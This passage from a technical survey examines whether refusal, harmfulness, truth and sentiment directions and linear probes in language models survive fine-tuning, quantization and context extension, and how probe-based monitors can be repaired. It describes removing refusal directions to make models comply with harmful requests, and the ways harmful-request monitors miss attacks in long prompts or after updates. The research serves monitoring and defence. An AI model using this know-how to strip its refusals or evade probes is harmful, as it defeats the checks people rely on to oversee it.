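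The Tülu model provides some evidence for this account. Its refusal direction also worked in Meta's Instruct model, although the two models were fine-tuned separately from the same base model. Adding the direction made Instruct refuse 98% of harmless requests, and removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%. The two models' refusal directions are therefore partly the same, which is easier to explain if the base model already had something that both rounds of fine-tuning strengthened.

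### When a working refusal direction appears

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tracked the refusal direction through the released checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, using 60 harmful requests. The base model rarely refused, and removing its estimated direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the requests and had a working refusal direction. The directions at the later checkpoints, after preference training and reinforcement learning, stayed closely aligned with one another across layers.

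Removing the refusal direction had a much smaller effect in the supervised checkpoint than in the later ones, even though the geometry was similar. The same pattern appears in the Llama family, where Tülu still refused 79% of harmful requests after Du and colleagues removed its own refusal direction. As with the sycophancy vectors in Olmo 3, a direction can remain stable while its effect on behavior changes.

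Labunets also proposes a reason why refusal ends up on one direction. Training on a refusal changes the activation from which the model chooses the first token of its answer. If that token is r, and the model currently gives each possible token k a probability pₖ, one step pushes the final-layer activation along

wᵣ − Σₖ pₖ wₖ

where wₖ is the vector that the output layer uses to score token k. Refusals tend to start alike, often with "I", so wᵣ is the same for many different harmful requests and the training pushes them all in a similar direction. At layer 7 of the finished model, the main axis of the changes such steps would cause had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. For random vectors of that size it would be about 0.02.

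This evidence comes from one small model, and Labunets calculated the pushes after the original training instead of recording them during it. But if the explanation is right, fine-tuning on plain long documents should barely change a refusal direction, because such training rarely requires the model to begin answering a harmful request.

### Harmfulness stays readable when refusal weakens

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, separated harm recognition from refusal by reading activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that follows the request and starts the assistant's turn. The model predicts the first word of its response at that last template token.

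They trained probes for harmfulness on eight assistants with 8 to 32 billion parameters, froze them, and applied them to 138 versions fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless data. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. To see what had happened inside, Cao and colleagues measured the separation

d′ = (average score on harmful requests − average score on harmless requests) / standard deviation

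and divided it by its value before fine-tuning, so that 1 means nothing was lost. The table gives medians.

| Measurement | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | End of template, refusal weakened | End of template, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe retrained on the new model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
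| Frozen probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The frozen probe worked as well as before at the end of the request in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The activations there had moved without affecting the probe, typically by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages in models whose refusals had weakened. At the end of the template, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests less well the more a model's refusals had weakened, with a rank correlation of −0.87. Harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had not moved.

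Retraining the probe recovered only some of the loss at the end of the template, so the direction had partly rotated and the signal had also weakened. The frozen probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.981, but at its old threshold it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals.

The row on length serves as a control. Length has nothing to do with harm, yet fine-tuning disturbed how it is represented at the end of the template, even where refusals held up. A refusal direction measured there before and after context extension will therefore probably move somewhat, whatever the training data. The row on other sources shows that the near-perfect results partly depend on the choice of requests. On unfamiliar requests, the probes were weaker before any fine-tuning and slightly weaker still afterwards.

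These two positions also help explain the disagreement about base models. Arditi and colleagues read their activations at a newline right after the request, with no template in between. In the base models, they may have found mostly a representation of harmfulness, which the assistant later uses to decide whether to refuse. Cao and colleagues didn't test base models, so this is only a plausible link.

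*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether probes for harmful requests still work after fine-tuning. The probes were trained on four base models, using 450 prompts in which the harmless requests contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to the developer's assistant and to a reasoning model that another company had made from the same base by distillation, which here meant training on 800,000 answers from a stronger model. The direction from harmless to harmful rotated by 17 to 34 degrees in the assistants and 31 to 35 degrees in the distilled models. Across these prompts and a second set, the probes' AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

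If rotation by an angle θ were the only source of loss, and activations varied equally in all directions, a frozen probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation. For the distilled models, the expected fraction is 82 to 86%. The probes kept 88 to 98%, so some of the rotation was probably in directions the probes don't use.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Under distillation, they rotated about as much as the harmfulness direction did. A 30-degree rotation was therefore typical of directions in these models, which is a good reason to include such controls in a study of context extension. The angles also depend on how the coordinates are scaled. Tsatsos first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model. Without this step, the cosine in one model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending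 on which prompts were used, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it.

### Sentiment has no direct test

The sentiment direction in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* came from a small artificial dataset but also tracked sentiment in ordinary text. No one seems to have published a test that applies a sentiment direction unchanged to a fine-tuned version of the same model, though two recent studies come close.

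Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, built sentiment probes for four base models, each from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews. They ran unlabelled texts through each base model and the assistant trained from it, fitted a linear map between the two, and used the map to transfer the probe to the assistant. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the transferred probes had 90% of the above-chance accuracy of the assistants' own probes. Adding unlabelled reviews to the fitting texts raised this to 101%. A random direction transferred through the map scored slightly below chance.

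So sentiment stays linearly readable after post-training, and a linear map is enough to find it. We can't tell from this whether the direction moved, because the map would undo a 5-degree rotation and an 80-degree rotation equally well. Armstrong and colleagues could find out for their four models by scoring the same probes without the map.

Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, extracted vectors for 171 emotions from the base and instruction-tuned versions of three sizes of Gemma 2. In all six models, the axis along which the vectors differed most ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. Positions on this axis correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.71 to 0.72 in the base models and 0.76 to 0.78 in the instruction-tuned models. The similarities between pairs of emotions also matched closely across the models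 compared.

This is weaker evidence for reusing a direction than it looks, because Hollowell's similarity measures couldn't detect a rotation shared by all 171 vectors. If post-training had rotated them all together, the similarities between them would be unchanged, but the old pleasantness axis would point the wrong way. The shared starting weights make such a rotation unlikely.

Hollowell also found a result more directly relevant to rotary rescaling. Vectors built from the token embeddings alone, before any layer had run, correlated with the pleasantness ratings at 0.48 to 0.51, so much of what a model represents about the pleasantness of emotions is available without attention. This fits the earlier prediction for single words like "delightful", but it isn't evidence that sentiment directions would still work for "not delightful" after rescaling.

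### What follows for context extension

None of these studies changed a model's rotary settings, so the rest is inference.

Context extension doesn't appear to change activations more than the distillation that left the harmfulness probes working, which gives some reason to expect concept directions to survive it. Tsatsos compared each prompt's activations in the base and distilled models and found cosines of 0.79 to 0.96. The corresponding averages for the fully extended models in *LongReD* were 0.91 to 0.95. The two studies averaged over tokens differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

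Of the three directions, truth has survived other fine-tuning best, so the team in the opening case could reasonably expect its probe and steering vector to keep working on short, affirmative statements. If they failed after extension, the new rotary angles would be a more likely cause than the extra training, since post-training changed the weights considerably without hurting truth directions. Negated statements would be the first thing to check.

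A sentiment direction should be more likely to survive context extension for single words than for whole clauses, because the model uses attention to gather a clause's sentiment. We can't infer from post-training results how well that process works with the new rotary position angles that context extension introduces.

The effect of context extension on a refusal direction depends on when the developer extends the model. Llama 3.1 and the recent Qwen models got their long context before post-training, when there was probably no working refusal direction to preserve, so a team that wants one has to estimate it in the finished assistant. Whether the direction survives matters more for a model like UltraLong, which Xu and colleagues extended when it was already a finished assistant. Training on long documents alone would probably leave its refusal direction mostly intact. The instruction examples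 that followed are a greater risk, since Cao and colleagues found that 1,600 harmless ones were often enough to weaken refusals and shrink the signal at the end of the template. In runs where this happened, half of the separation there was typically gone after 25 of 200 steps.

A monitor for harmful requests should therefore be more reliable when it reads the end of the request than when it reads the end of the template. Reading both positions before extension, after extension, and after any instruction tuning would show which stage caused a loss.

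## Whether frozen probes survive model updates and how they are repaired

The comparisons of base models and assistants follow a few directions through one large round of training. Duan studied smaller updates, like those operators make to deployed models, and counted how often a frozen probe stopped working. None of these updates extended the context, but Duan's benchmark also tested repairs that a team could try after a context extension.

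### How often frozen probes failed

Duan trained linear probes on two assistants, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to detect four properties of a prompt: whether it was harmful, whether it contained personal information, whether it described a high-stakes situation, and whether a model should refuse it (which Duan calls "refusal-compliance"). Each probe read the activation at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, at one of six layers. Duan trained five versions of each probe on different subsamples of the data.

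Duan then applied twelve updates. Five were forms of quantization, and the other seven used LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights. Three of the LoRA updates taught general instruction following, safer behaviour and the removal of personal information, respectively, and three merged those same corrections permanently into the weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a safety correction on top of a quantized model. Duan completed 2,520 of the full grid's 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, because three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen.

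The table shows how AUROC changed (0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking).

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Cells that lost at least 0.05 | Cells that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
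| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The LoRA and merged LoRA rows are nearly duplicates, because merging a correction barely changes what the model computes. The table's fine-tuning results therefore come from only four trained corrections per model, which is much less evidence than a reader might assume from the 1,680 cells. In a separate check, Duan trained the safety correction from three random seeds and got similar losses each time.

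Losses also varied by concept. Over all twelve updates, 57% of the privacy cells lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. Privacy probes may have done worst partly because some updates retrained how the models handle personal information. They were also the weakest probes to begin with, at a median AUROC of 0.85.

### Drift or erasure

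Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations to find out whether a concept had moved or become unreadable to any linear probe, and measured how much of the lost performance they recovered. If a probe fell from 0.90 to 0.80 and its replacement scored 0.898, the recovered fraction would be 0.98. The median over 42 cells was 0.981, so in most cases the concept had moved but was still linearly readable.

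A new probe needs labelled examples, though, so Duan also tested cheaper repairs in a fixed order:

1. Keep the old probe as it is.
2. Run the same unlabelled texts through both models, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. This is realignment.
3. Recalibrate the probe's scores.
4. Train a small classifier on a few labelled examples.
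5. Retrain the probe in full.

A repair counted as a success if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised it above 0.70. Of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair and realignment repaired the other 111, so the last three steps were never needed. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched texts made the probes much worse, so realignment's success depended on fitting the map on matched texts.

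The success rule is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 is still above 0.70 before any repair. The scores after realignment are more convincing. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought them back to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The harmfulness probes ended at 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally.

### Three maps between old and new activations

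Shire and Kim point out that Duan doesn't specify how to fit the map. Different maps fix different problems. Let x be a text's activation in the old model and y its activation in the new one, with averages μₓ and μᵧ over the same unlabelled texts. Each repair turns y into an estimate x̂ of the old activation.

The simplest is recentring, which subtracts the average change:

x̂ = y − (μᵧ − μₓ)

For a single probe, this is the same as raising its threshold by w · (μᵧ − μₓ), so it removes only a shared offset.

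An orthogonal map also undoes a rotation:

x̂ = μₓ + Q(y − μᵧ),  with QᵀQ = I

The best Q minimises the total squared distance between x̂ and x over the texts. Finding it is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of Σᵢ (xᵢ − μₓ)(yᵢ − μᵧ)ᵀ is UDVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ. Because Q preserves lengths and angles, it can't correct for a concept that has become weaker or mixed with another.

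A general linear map replaces Q with an unrestricted matrix A, which can stretch and unmix directions as well as turn them.

Suppose a truth probe is w = (1, 0) with a threshold of 0, and a true and a false statement have activations (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Context-extension fine-tuning rotates every activation by 53 degrees and then adds (3, 1), which moves the two statements to (2, 3) and (4, −1). The old probe now scores them 2 and 4, so it labels both true. Recentring moves them to (−1, 2) and (1, −2), which the probe scores −1 and 1, so both labels are wrong. An orthogonal map fitted on enough other texts rotates the recentred activations back and recovers the original scores of 1 and −1.

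The team could convert the probe instead of the activations. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* describes how to do this for classifiers in general, by rotating the weights and then correcting the threshold for the two averages.

w′ = Qᵀw  and  T′ = T − w · μₓ + w′ · μᵧ

Here, w′ is (0.6, 0.8) and T′ is 2.6. The true statement scores 3.6 and the false one 1.6, so both labels are right again. (*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) uses the formula to move a classifier between separately trained networks.)

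Suppose that extension mixes two features, so that an activation with truth t and formality f moves from (t, f) to (t + f, f). A true but very informal statement at (1, −3) moves to (−2, −3), and the old probe labels it false. If truth and formality vary equally and independently in the unlabelled texts, the best orthogonal map rotates the activations by 27 degrees, and the score becomes 0.89t + 0.45f. This statement then scores −0.45, so the probe still labels it false. A general linear map can subtract f completely and recover the score of 1. If extension had removed t from the activations, no map could recover it.

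The general map needs a lot of data because it is so flexible. For activations of 4,096 entries, A has almost 17 million entries, and with fewer than 4,096 texts infinitely many matrices fit equally well. Ridge regression picks one by penalising large entries, which pulls the mapped activations towards their average. Even without the penalty, regression predictions vary less than the true values when the fit is imperfect. If mapped scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the old ones and follow a normal curve, a threshold that used to flag 1% of harmless prompts flags only about 0.5%.

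Shire and Kim realigned probes in 27 cases, each an update or a pairing of an update with a dataset, using ridge regression and orthogonal maps. Both kinds of map preserved the ranking, as did the frozen probes. But the share of harmless prompts flagged missed its 1% target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with orthogonal maps, so a team that realigns a probe still has to set a new threshold.

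Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts worked much better. In the nine cases for which Shire and Kim report results, it brought the flagged share to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. But it can't restore lost detection. For Mistral 7B, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% afterwards, at the same rate of false alarms.

Recentring goes wrong if the two averages come from different mixtures of text. Suppose harmful prompts score +1 on average and harmless ones −1, and the old average of 0 comes from equal numbers of each. Computing the new average from harmless prompts alone and moving it to 0 raises every harmless prompt's score by 1. Shire and Kim saw this effect when they recentred and rescaled each coordinate using mostly harmless traffic. The probes flagged 5 to 24 times as many harmless prompts as intended, which was worse than no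 repair in eight of nine cases. When the repair used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the probes flagged 1.0 to 1.7 times as many as intended.

### Carrying steering vectors across

A steering vector needs the opposite map from a probe. The team adds it to the new model's activations, so the map has to lead from old to new. Because the vector is a difference between two activations, the offset cancels. With B as the matrix that predicts new activations from old ones, and A as the matrix that predicts old from new, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* derives

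v′ = Bv  for a steering vector,  w′ = Aᵀw  for a probe

In the example where formality leaks into the truth axis, v′ is still (1, 0) but w′ is (1, −1), so the old steering vector would still work while the old probe would fail. The two rules give the same result only if the map is orthogonal. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which maps steering vectors from small models to larger ones, gives a formula that adds the offset to the vector as well. For a difference of means, that addition is a mistake, and it could cause serious errors after an extension that shifts all activations by a large amount.

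Linear maps can transfer steering vectors even between models that never shared weights. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, used least squares to fit maps between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then transferred vectors for eleven concepts, including sycophancy, refusal and happiness. Their main table compares steering with a transferred vector to no steering in 108 cases, and the vector moved the model the wrong way in 10 of them. That number rose to 22 when they fitted the map on texts about a different concept. (They report 4 and 17 failures out of 216 cases in the text, which doesn't match the tables.) The vectors generally didn't work without a map or with a random one.

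The choice of texts also affected the strength of steering. A harmfulness vector from Llama 3.1 made 96% of Llama 2's answers harmful when the map was fitted on texts about harmfulness, but only 36% when it was fitted on texts about something else. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect when they transferred sentiment probes. A team that wants to keep using a truth vector should therefore include plenty of true and false statements among the unlabelled texts.

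*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fits the map without texts, using the vectors with which each model's output layer scores 100,000 tokens. Steering vectors mapped from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters then steered the 8-billion-parameter model, in most cases much as its own vectors did. This method is poorly suited to context extension because the output vectors of the original and extended models are probably almost identical. The map would therefore return a nearly unchanged steering vector, even if the new rotary angles had changed the intermediate layers substantially.

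### Describing an activation by its angles to other texts

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map. They choose a few hundred anchor texts and describe each activation x by its angles to the anchors' activations a₁ to aₖ:

r(x) = (angle(x, a₁), …, angle(x, aₖ))

The probe reads these angles instead of the activation. If an update rotates x and the anchors together, the angles stay the same.

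To test this after model updates, they trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones containing similar alarming words. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table shows the change in AUROC, in hundredths, after LoRA training. The anchors kept their activations from the original model, except in the last column.

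| Model and examples | Ordinary probe | Angles over six layers | Angles in one layer | One layer, anchors recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 256 | −9.7 | −3.3 | −6.8 | −4.0 |
| 3B, 512 | −8.0 | −3.6 | −4.0 | −2.6 |
| 7B, 256 | −8.1 | −0.3 | −13.0 | −6.7 |
| 7B, 512 | −5.1 | −0.4 | −6.5 | −3.3 |

Angles computed over six layers at once greatly reduced the loss. Angles computed within a single layer increased it in the 7B model, by almost 5 points in one case. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining layers. An ordinary probe trained on all six layers would show how much, but the comparison includes only single-layer ordinary probes.

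Recomputing the anchors in the updated model helped the single-layer probes in this table. For the six-layer probes, it made little difference after 256 examples of LoRA training, but after 512 examples it increased the 3B model's loss from 3.6 to 6.5 points. This may be because adding the same offset to every activation changes the angles between them. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart, but adding (1, 1) to both leaves them 37 degrees apart. Since rotary rescaling can shift many activations together, a team using this method after context extension should probably recentre the activations before computing the angles.

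### Recognising harm and triggering refusal

Duan's most stable probe was the one for refusal-compliance, yet Du and colleagues found that refusal directions from base models mostly fail in the assistants made from them. The two results are compatible because a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it, as Cao and colleagues showed. Du and colleagues counted refusals, while Duan used labels from XSTest, which classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe regardless of how the model responds. Duan concludes that retraining a behaviour need not spoil the monitor for it, but this monitor did not measure whether the model refused.

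A frozen probe may partly detect the wording of the prompt, which model updates don't change. Tsatsos compared probes for unsafe prompts with a classifier that used only the text. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on XSTest, but on a second set of prompts the advantage was as small as 0.03 in one model. The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but weren't.

Even recognition of unsafe prompts isn't always stable. The ordinary probes in Bakker and Louizos's experiments also separated safe from unsafe XSTest prompts, but they lost 5 to 10 points, and one of the models was the same Qwen 7B that Duan used. Neither study explains why the results differ. A high AUROC on unsafe prompts can't show that a refusal direction has survived context extension. To test that, the team would have to add or remove the direction and count refusals.

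### How far this applies to context extension

Context extension usually trains all the weights, while the LoRA updates Duan studied train only a small correction. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study that followed frozen probes through the full post-training of Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B. Realignment without labels closed much of the gap to a retrained probe, but sometimes the repair was incomplete, and sometimes it made the probe worse. Every repair worked in Duan's study, but that may not hold for heavier training.

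Extension also uses far more text, but more training doesn't always do more damage. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA for 25, 100 and 400 steps on general instructions and on two sets of safety data. With all three kinds of data, the share of harmless prompts flagged was furthest from its target after 25 steps. The kind of data mattered more than the number of steps, since the error was 5 to 7 times as large with safety data as with general instructions. Training on long documents mixed with ordinary short text should be closer to training on general instructions. It also rewards the model for predicting ordinary text as well as before, and Duan suggests that quantization spares probes because it, too, aims to preserve the model's outputs. However, LoRA runs of at most 400 steps are weak evidence about the effects of training on 800 billion tokens.

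Duan's benchmark includes no comparable change to attention. The closest evidence comes from four public releases in which Shire and Kim found new RoPE settings.

| Update | Change in settings | AUROC before and after | Harmless prompts flagged, relative to before | Harmful prompts flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B | RoPE rescaled, window from 8,192 to 131,072 | 0.916, 0.916 | 3.2 times | 42%, 57% |
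| The same, Instruct versions | The same | 0.981, 0.981 | 2.3 times | 77%, 84% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | Base from 10,000 to 1 million, sliding window removed | 0.978, 0.973 | 0.06 times | 74%, 37% |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | RoPE scaling factors changed | 0.978, 0.977 | 1.2 times | 73%, 74% |

None of these pairs isolates context extension, but the two Llama base models come closest to testing a frozen probe across a large one. The probe's ranking didn't change, which is good evidence that the two models share most of their axes. By contrast, when Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have activations of the same size but different origins, the probes did no better than chance on factual questions. At the old threshold, however, the probe moved between the Llama base models flagged more than three times as many harmless prompts.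 The argument about shared offsets predicts this combination of a stable ranking and more false positives.

After the Mistral Instruct update, the probe missed nearly two thirds of harmful prompts. The base versions of the same two releases had the same change in RoPE settings and attention window, but the share of harmless prompts flagged at the probe's chosen layer barely changed, at 1.01 times its earlier value. This suggests that the new instruction tuning moved the scores more than the new rotary angles did, although the comparison is loose because Shire and Kim used different prompts and formats for the two pairs.

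## Whether directions found on short texts hold on long inputs

Nearly all the tests of concept directions so far used short prompts. A direction could pass them all in the extended model and still fail at the end of a 60,000-token contract, because the activation at a token depends on all the text before it.

Attention alone gives a reason to expect trouble. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so every added token competes for a share. Suppose a head that helps build the truth direction scores a city's name 8 points above every other token in the input. Its weight on that name is

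e⁸ / (e⁸ + n − 1)

which is 0.86 in an input of n = 500 tokens but only 0.05 in one of 60,000. YaRN's temperature works against this dilution. Multiplying all scores by 1.46, as it does for an eightfold extension, brings the weight at 60,000 tokens back up to 0.66. Training on long texts may widen the gap further, but only for heads that help predict long documents.

Late in a long input, positional vectors may also add an offset that was absent from the probe's training data. The content of the earlier text, regardless of its length, can change which statements the model treats as true.

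### Varying the length and the model separately

To separate these effects from a change in the weights, the team can put neutral padding of several lengths in front of the same true and false statements, and read the old direction at the same final token each time. The original model can take part up to its limit of 8,192 tokens. Suppose the true and false statements are this many standard deviations apart along the old direction:

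| Padding before the statement | Original model | Extended model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 6,000 tokens | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 60,000 tokens | Beyond its limit | 1.9 |

In this invented example, extension causes a drop of 0.2 at both lengths the models share, and 6,000 tokens of padding cause a drop of 0.4 in both models. The large drop, from 3.4 to 1.9, appears only as the input to the extended model gets longer. Estimating a new direction at 60,000 tokens would show whether the old one had rotated or the signal had weakened. If researchers want to explain the drop, they can also run the crossed design of weights and rotary settings with padding.

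The table starts at 50 tokens of earlier text instead of none because the presence of any earlier text can matter more than its length. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes an exploratory test that re-estimated steering vectors with increasing numbers of examples in the prompt. Cosine similarity to the vector estimated without examples dropped suddenly with the first example, while similarity to the 128-example vector rose slowly. A team that compared statements with no earlier text to statements after 60,000 tokens could mistake this initial drop for an effect of length.

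The padding has to come before the statement, since a token can't attend to later text. Each padding text should precede true and false statements equally often, so that any offset it causes cancels in the difference of means. Random tokens are a poor choice of padding. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found that random tokens impaired GPT-4.1-nano's performance on a set of tasks more than passages of fiction did. The test takes less compute than it might seem to, because the model can process each padding text once, store its keys and values, and reuse them for every statement.

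### How a probe combines many tokens

A monitor often has to judge a whole prompt, so it must combine the scores of all the tokens into one, a step called pooling. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the pooling method largely determines whether a probe trained on short texts works on long ones. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The long harmful prompts surrounded such a request with code, and the long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

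The simplest pooling takes the mean of the token scores:

(1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Suppose each token of a 100-token harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt, the mean score is 2, above a threshold of zero. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the request.

An alternative keeps a moving average,

mⱼ = ½ (w · xⱼ) + ½ mⱼ₋₁

and uses its highest value anywhere in the prompt. That value comes close to 5 at both lengths. But a maximum over more tokens also has more chances to be high by accident. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

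Kramár and colleagues' best designs avoid both problems fairly well. One passes each token's activation through a small network that produces a value and an attention weight. It then takes the weighted average of the values within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. They found another design with AlphaEvolve, an automated search over program code. All the probes in the table except the marked one were trained on short texts.

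| Probe and pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
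| AlphaEvolve design | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Attention over the whole prompt, also trained on long texts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The AlphaEvolve probe scored 2.53%, close to the 2.38% of the probe trained on long texts, and long-text training took 22 times the resources. The last column covers nine test sets, most of them short, and weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe trained on long texts was still clearly better on long attacks alone.

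The two linear probes are the most informative about concept directions because the others are nonlinear. Both had the same training and differed only in pooling at test time, although the best of 100 training runs was chosen separately for each. A near-total failure on long prompts can therefore come from averaging, even if the direction still picks out the right tokens. However, the test is easier than it looks because some of the harmful requests were at the very start of the prompt, where the code that followed couldn't change their activations. The rate of false alarms was also high, so the team would need a threshold set on long harmless documents.

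### Learned features at 8,192 tokens

Sparse autoencoders provide a broader but less specific test. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from the few that are active. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained a set of them for Llama 3.1 8B on texts cut to 1,024 tokens, then tested them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features had risen from 50 to 55. The decline in reconstruction quality levelled off towards the end of the documents.

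So most of the dictionary still worked at eight times the training length. The rise in active features looks like a mild case of the threshold problem, since a feature counts as active only when it exceeds a fixed value. Part of the 12% may be due to the kind of document rather than its length, because the long texts came from a different source. The test covered only a small part of Llama 3.1's 128,000-token window. An average error also can't show what happened to any single direction, such as the one for truth.

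### Truth scores depend on earlier text

Even one irrelevant sentence can change a truth probe's output. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested statements that followed a premise. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" supports "The children are wet". They also replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters, neither of which should affect whether the statement is true.

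The table shows how far each replacement moved the output of a difference-of-means probe in Llama 2 7B, as a multiple of the real premise's effect. A value of 1 means the irrelevant text moved the output as far as the real premise did.

| Statements | Probe trained on | Unrelated premise | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Statements alone | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| School science | Statements after premises | 0.61 | 0.51 |
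| Picture descriptions | Statements alone | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Picture descriptions | Statements after premises | 0.73 | 0.53 |

In the science set, for example, the real premise raised the first probe's average output for supported statements from 0.49 to 0.71. Training with premises present helped in both sets, which suggests that a team planning to monitor long documents should include some earlier text in its training examples. A larger model, Llama 2 13B, wasn't consistently better.

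Schouten and colleagues also moved the premise's representation along the truth direction in the 13B model. This lowered the scored probability that statements following from the premise were true by up to about ten percentage points. An error early in a long document could therefore affect the truth scores of later statements, though in this experiment the premise and the statements were only a sentence or so apart.

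### Conversations that reverse a truth direction

The most striking changes come from a conversation's content, with the weights unchanged. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B. They fitted it on general yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and measured it while the model processed the answer "Yes" or "No". The margin for each question is the factual answer's score minus the false answer's, so a negative margin means that the direction scores the false answer higher.

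The researchers' first version of the direction failed after three short exchanges in which the user declared "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. They suspected that it tracked the expected answer rather than the true one, so they added opposite-day prompts to the training data. They then replayed two scripted conversations, one in which the model discussed its own consciousness and another in which it described the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

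On general questions, the margin stayed roughly the same through both conversations. On questions about the topic being discussed, it became negative. The model's own answers changed in the same way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
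| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The role the model was playing seems to matter most in this reversal, and length doesn't explain it. When the researchers asked for a ten-page science-fiction story, the margin barely moved. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, it swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so a test on a small model could easily miss it.

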